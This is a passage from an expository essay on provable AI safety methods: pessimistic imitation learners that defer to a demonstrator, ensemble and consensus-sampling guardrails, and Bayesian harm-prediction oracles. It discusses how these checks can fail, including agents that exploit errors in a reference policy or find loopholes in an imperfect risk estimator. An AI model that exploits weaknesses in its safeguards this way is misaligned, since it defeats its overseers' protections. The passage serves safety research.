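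|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.005 | 960 million |
| One in a million | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10³¹ |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 9 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ | 6 × 10¹²¹¹ |

An α of 10⁻³⁰³ would probably make the imitator useless. Its plausible set would include models about 1,000 bits longer than the leading one. A program needs only about 50 bits to single out the trillionth step, so one of these models could copy the leading model until then and do something else at that step. Other models could do the same at other steps, so the imitator would have to ask for help at nearly every step of any realistic lifetime.

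Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest recording many of the demonstrator's actions first and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half of the remaining weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation roughly doubles the true model's weight, so about a thousand such observations could make up for 1,000 bits. But progress is slow if each wrong model differs from the true one at only one step. Designers who raise α after this training are relying on the true model being among the leading models. They can't check this, because they don't know which model is μ, and the paper gives no general method for estimating its weight.

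### How often it asks

Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ |A|·α⁻³·(24/w(μ) + 12),

where the sum runs over all time and |A| is the number of possible actions. The cube arises because the imitator learns only when it asks. The expected sum of squared disagreements between plausible models is finite if we count only the steps at which the demonstrator acts. Those steps occur with probability θ, which supplies the third factor.

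A finite sum of cubes means that θ must tend to zero, but the total number of requests may still be infinite. For example, if θ is 1/√t at step t, the cubes add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would still make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and 63,000 in the first billion.

The result also barely limits when requests come. If S is the bound on the sum of cubes, the expected number of requests in the first t steps is at most t^(2/3)·S^(1/3), which is less than t only when t is greater than S. In the best case in the table, the imitator could therefore ask at every one of the first 960 million steps, or at about 10% of the first trillion. A burst of requests could also come late, when something new happens.

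Actual performance can be far better than the bound. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits after receiving strong evidence that the recommendations don't follow the right probabilities.

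With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation at only three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with about 4% of recommendations. The theoretical bound on the sum of cubes for this problem is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The simulation shows that the imitator can be practical when its model class is small and contains the truth, as it did here by construction.

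Another of their theorems limits how likely a bad event can become when the imitator acts in place of the demonstrator, but this limit is similarly loose. With the numbers from the restaurant example, it is below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is less than e^(−6×10¹⁹), so the theorem is informative mainly about events that the demonstrator would never cause.

### What the repair costs

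Nobody can run this imitator with the universal prior, because even the ordinary Bayesian version is uncomputable. Restricting the models to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable but still far too slow to use. Cohen and colleagues call the lack of a practical approximation the biggest limitation of their work. They report no experiments with a pessimistic reference policy and knew of no leading language model trained this way.

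The assumption that the true demonstrator is in the model class is just as demanding. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that a computational model of a person will never match that person exactly. If every plausible model gave a forbidden action a probability of 1%, their predictions would agree, so the imitator would take the action 1% of the time without asking for help. A KL-regularised agent could then take the action with certainty, with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, as before. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think that an imitator whose best model rarely causes a bad event would probably rarely cause it too, but they have not proved this.

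The guarantee limits what the agent can do. If no demonstrator would ever make a certain chess move, the agent can't make it either, however good the move is. The agent can still outperform people by consistently choosing the best of the things they might do. Cohen and colleagues expect this to allow "decently-superhuman" performance, but well short of the best an unrestricted agent could achieve.

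People must also be available to answer. An agent that takes ten actions a second and asks 1% of the time makes 8,640 requests a day, one every ten seconds. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a 2021 system by Hoque and others that interrupts people less often, though it makes more requests in total. It starts asking when its estimated error passes one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one.

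The same tension arose in an earlier agent by Cohen and Hutter, described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world models, and it can defer to a mentor. A comment on Cohen's forum post about the agent (posted as michaelcohen) repeats his warning that enough pessimism to be confident of safety might make the agent defer all the time. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* adopts this agent's idea of a worst case over plausible models and proves that deferral eventually becomes rare, though this may not happen soon enough to be useful.

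Despite these drawbacks, an agent may have to ask for help where one mistake is irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that most learning algorithms try everything and see what works, which makes sense only if no single mistake is too harmful. It studies when an agent with access to a supervisor can be formally guaranteed to avoid catastrophe.

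### Ensembles

An obvious way to approximate the set of plausible models is to train several networks. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite a 2019 system by Menda and others in which an ensemble of imitators defers to the demonstrator when its members disagree enough. Its developers found that this made the imitator more robust, but they tested it in an environment that restarts after a failure.

Cohen and colleagues say an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Suppose each of ten networks has an independent 30% chance of learning that the payments staff refuse transfers during an outage. There is then a 97% chance that at least one network learns this and vetoes approval. But if the networks share an architecture and training data, they may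 all learn the same wrong rule, and their agreement would not protect against it.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a practical algorithm for combining models when only some of them are safe. The designers choose a number s and assume that this many of the models are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, samples an output from it, and calculates each model's probability of giving that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

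With s = 1 and R = 1, this algorithm reproduces the pessimistic imitator for a fixed set of models. For the models with probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), it outputs the two actions with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and abstains 20% of the time. A second round raises these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.36 and lowers abstention to 4%. It also weakens the guarantee, because the probability of any set of unsafe outputs can be up to R times its average among the s safest models.

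The algorithm abstains less because it compares whole outputs rather than single tokens. If the two models differed in the same way at each of 100 tokens, an imitator that checked every token would have a 0.8¹⁰⁰ chance of finishing without asking, or about two in ten billion. The models' distributions over whole texts would overlap by about 4%, so with s = 1 the algorithm would accept a text in about 4% of rounds. Even so, Kalai and colleagues call small overlap a crucial limitation, because harmless language models may rarely give the same text similar probabilities. The guarantee applies to each prompt separately and fails on any prompt where all the models are unsafe.

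*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead takes the minimum over an ensemble of reward estimates for each answer, and keeps the usual KL penalty. This guards against answers that one reward estimate overrates, but it does not correct any faults in the reference policy.

### Cautious prediction of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) also uses the set of plausible models to check individual actions. Here the models are theories of the world that predict how likely an action is to cause harm, and a guardrail rejects the action if any plausible theory's estimate is above a threshold. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the plausible theories is at least the true probability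 of harm at every step.

Taking the maximum can give a very different answer from averaging. Suppose a theory with a weight of 99% predicts that an action is harmless and one with a weight of 1% predicts certain disaster. The average probability of harm is 1%, so a guardrail that used the average with a threshold of 5% would allow the action. The cautious guardrail would reject it for any α up to 0.01.

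An experiment tested both kinds of guardrail on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten options and ended the episode in an explosion if a reward was too high. With α close to 1, the cautious guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were common. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. For values in between, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average. The experiment had 1,024 possible theories of the rewards, all starting with equal weight, so limiting the failure rate to 1% under the theorem's guarantee would require an α of about one in 100,000, which is in the range where the guardrail rejects almost everything.

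Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that finding the plausible set is much harder than just approximating the posterior. They also ask how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in an imperfect risk estimator. A KL-regularised agent exploits errors in its reference policy in the same way, so using a separate guardrail for caution does not remove the problem.

A more recent proposal, Scientist AI, tries to make the predictor itself trustworthy. It is a project of Bengio's organisation LawZero, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the case for it. The predictor approximates the Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. Its training data distinguish facts from claims people have made, so that it estimates what is true instead of imitating what people say. Training never rewards a prediction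 for its effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would make harm too much more likely than abstaining would.

They prove, under assumptions about the training process, that it is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite the guardrail. They argue that such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is rare by chance and not directly encouraged by training. The result does not cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety relative to the posterior, which may miss a hazard. An unfamiliar situation like the payments outage can leave a predictor uncertain in these ways, so the proof does not replace the pessimistic imitator's guarantee.

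*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests a way to combine the two approaches. If the predictor outputs a range for the probability of harm instead of a single number, the guardrail can use the top of the range and choose whether to deploy an answer, abstain or defer.

Both versions need a predictor whose probabilities are consistent with one another. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current frontier language models, with no special training for this, obey the law of total probability. Under this law, a direct estimate of an event's probability must equal the average of the estimates under each possible explanation, weighted by how likely each explanation is. A predictor that violates the law could pass or reject the same action as safe depending on how the question is asked.
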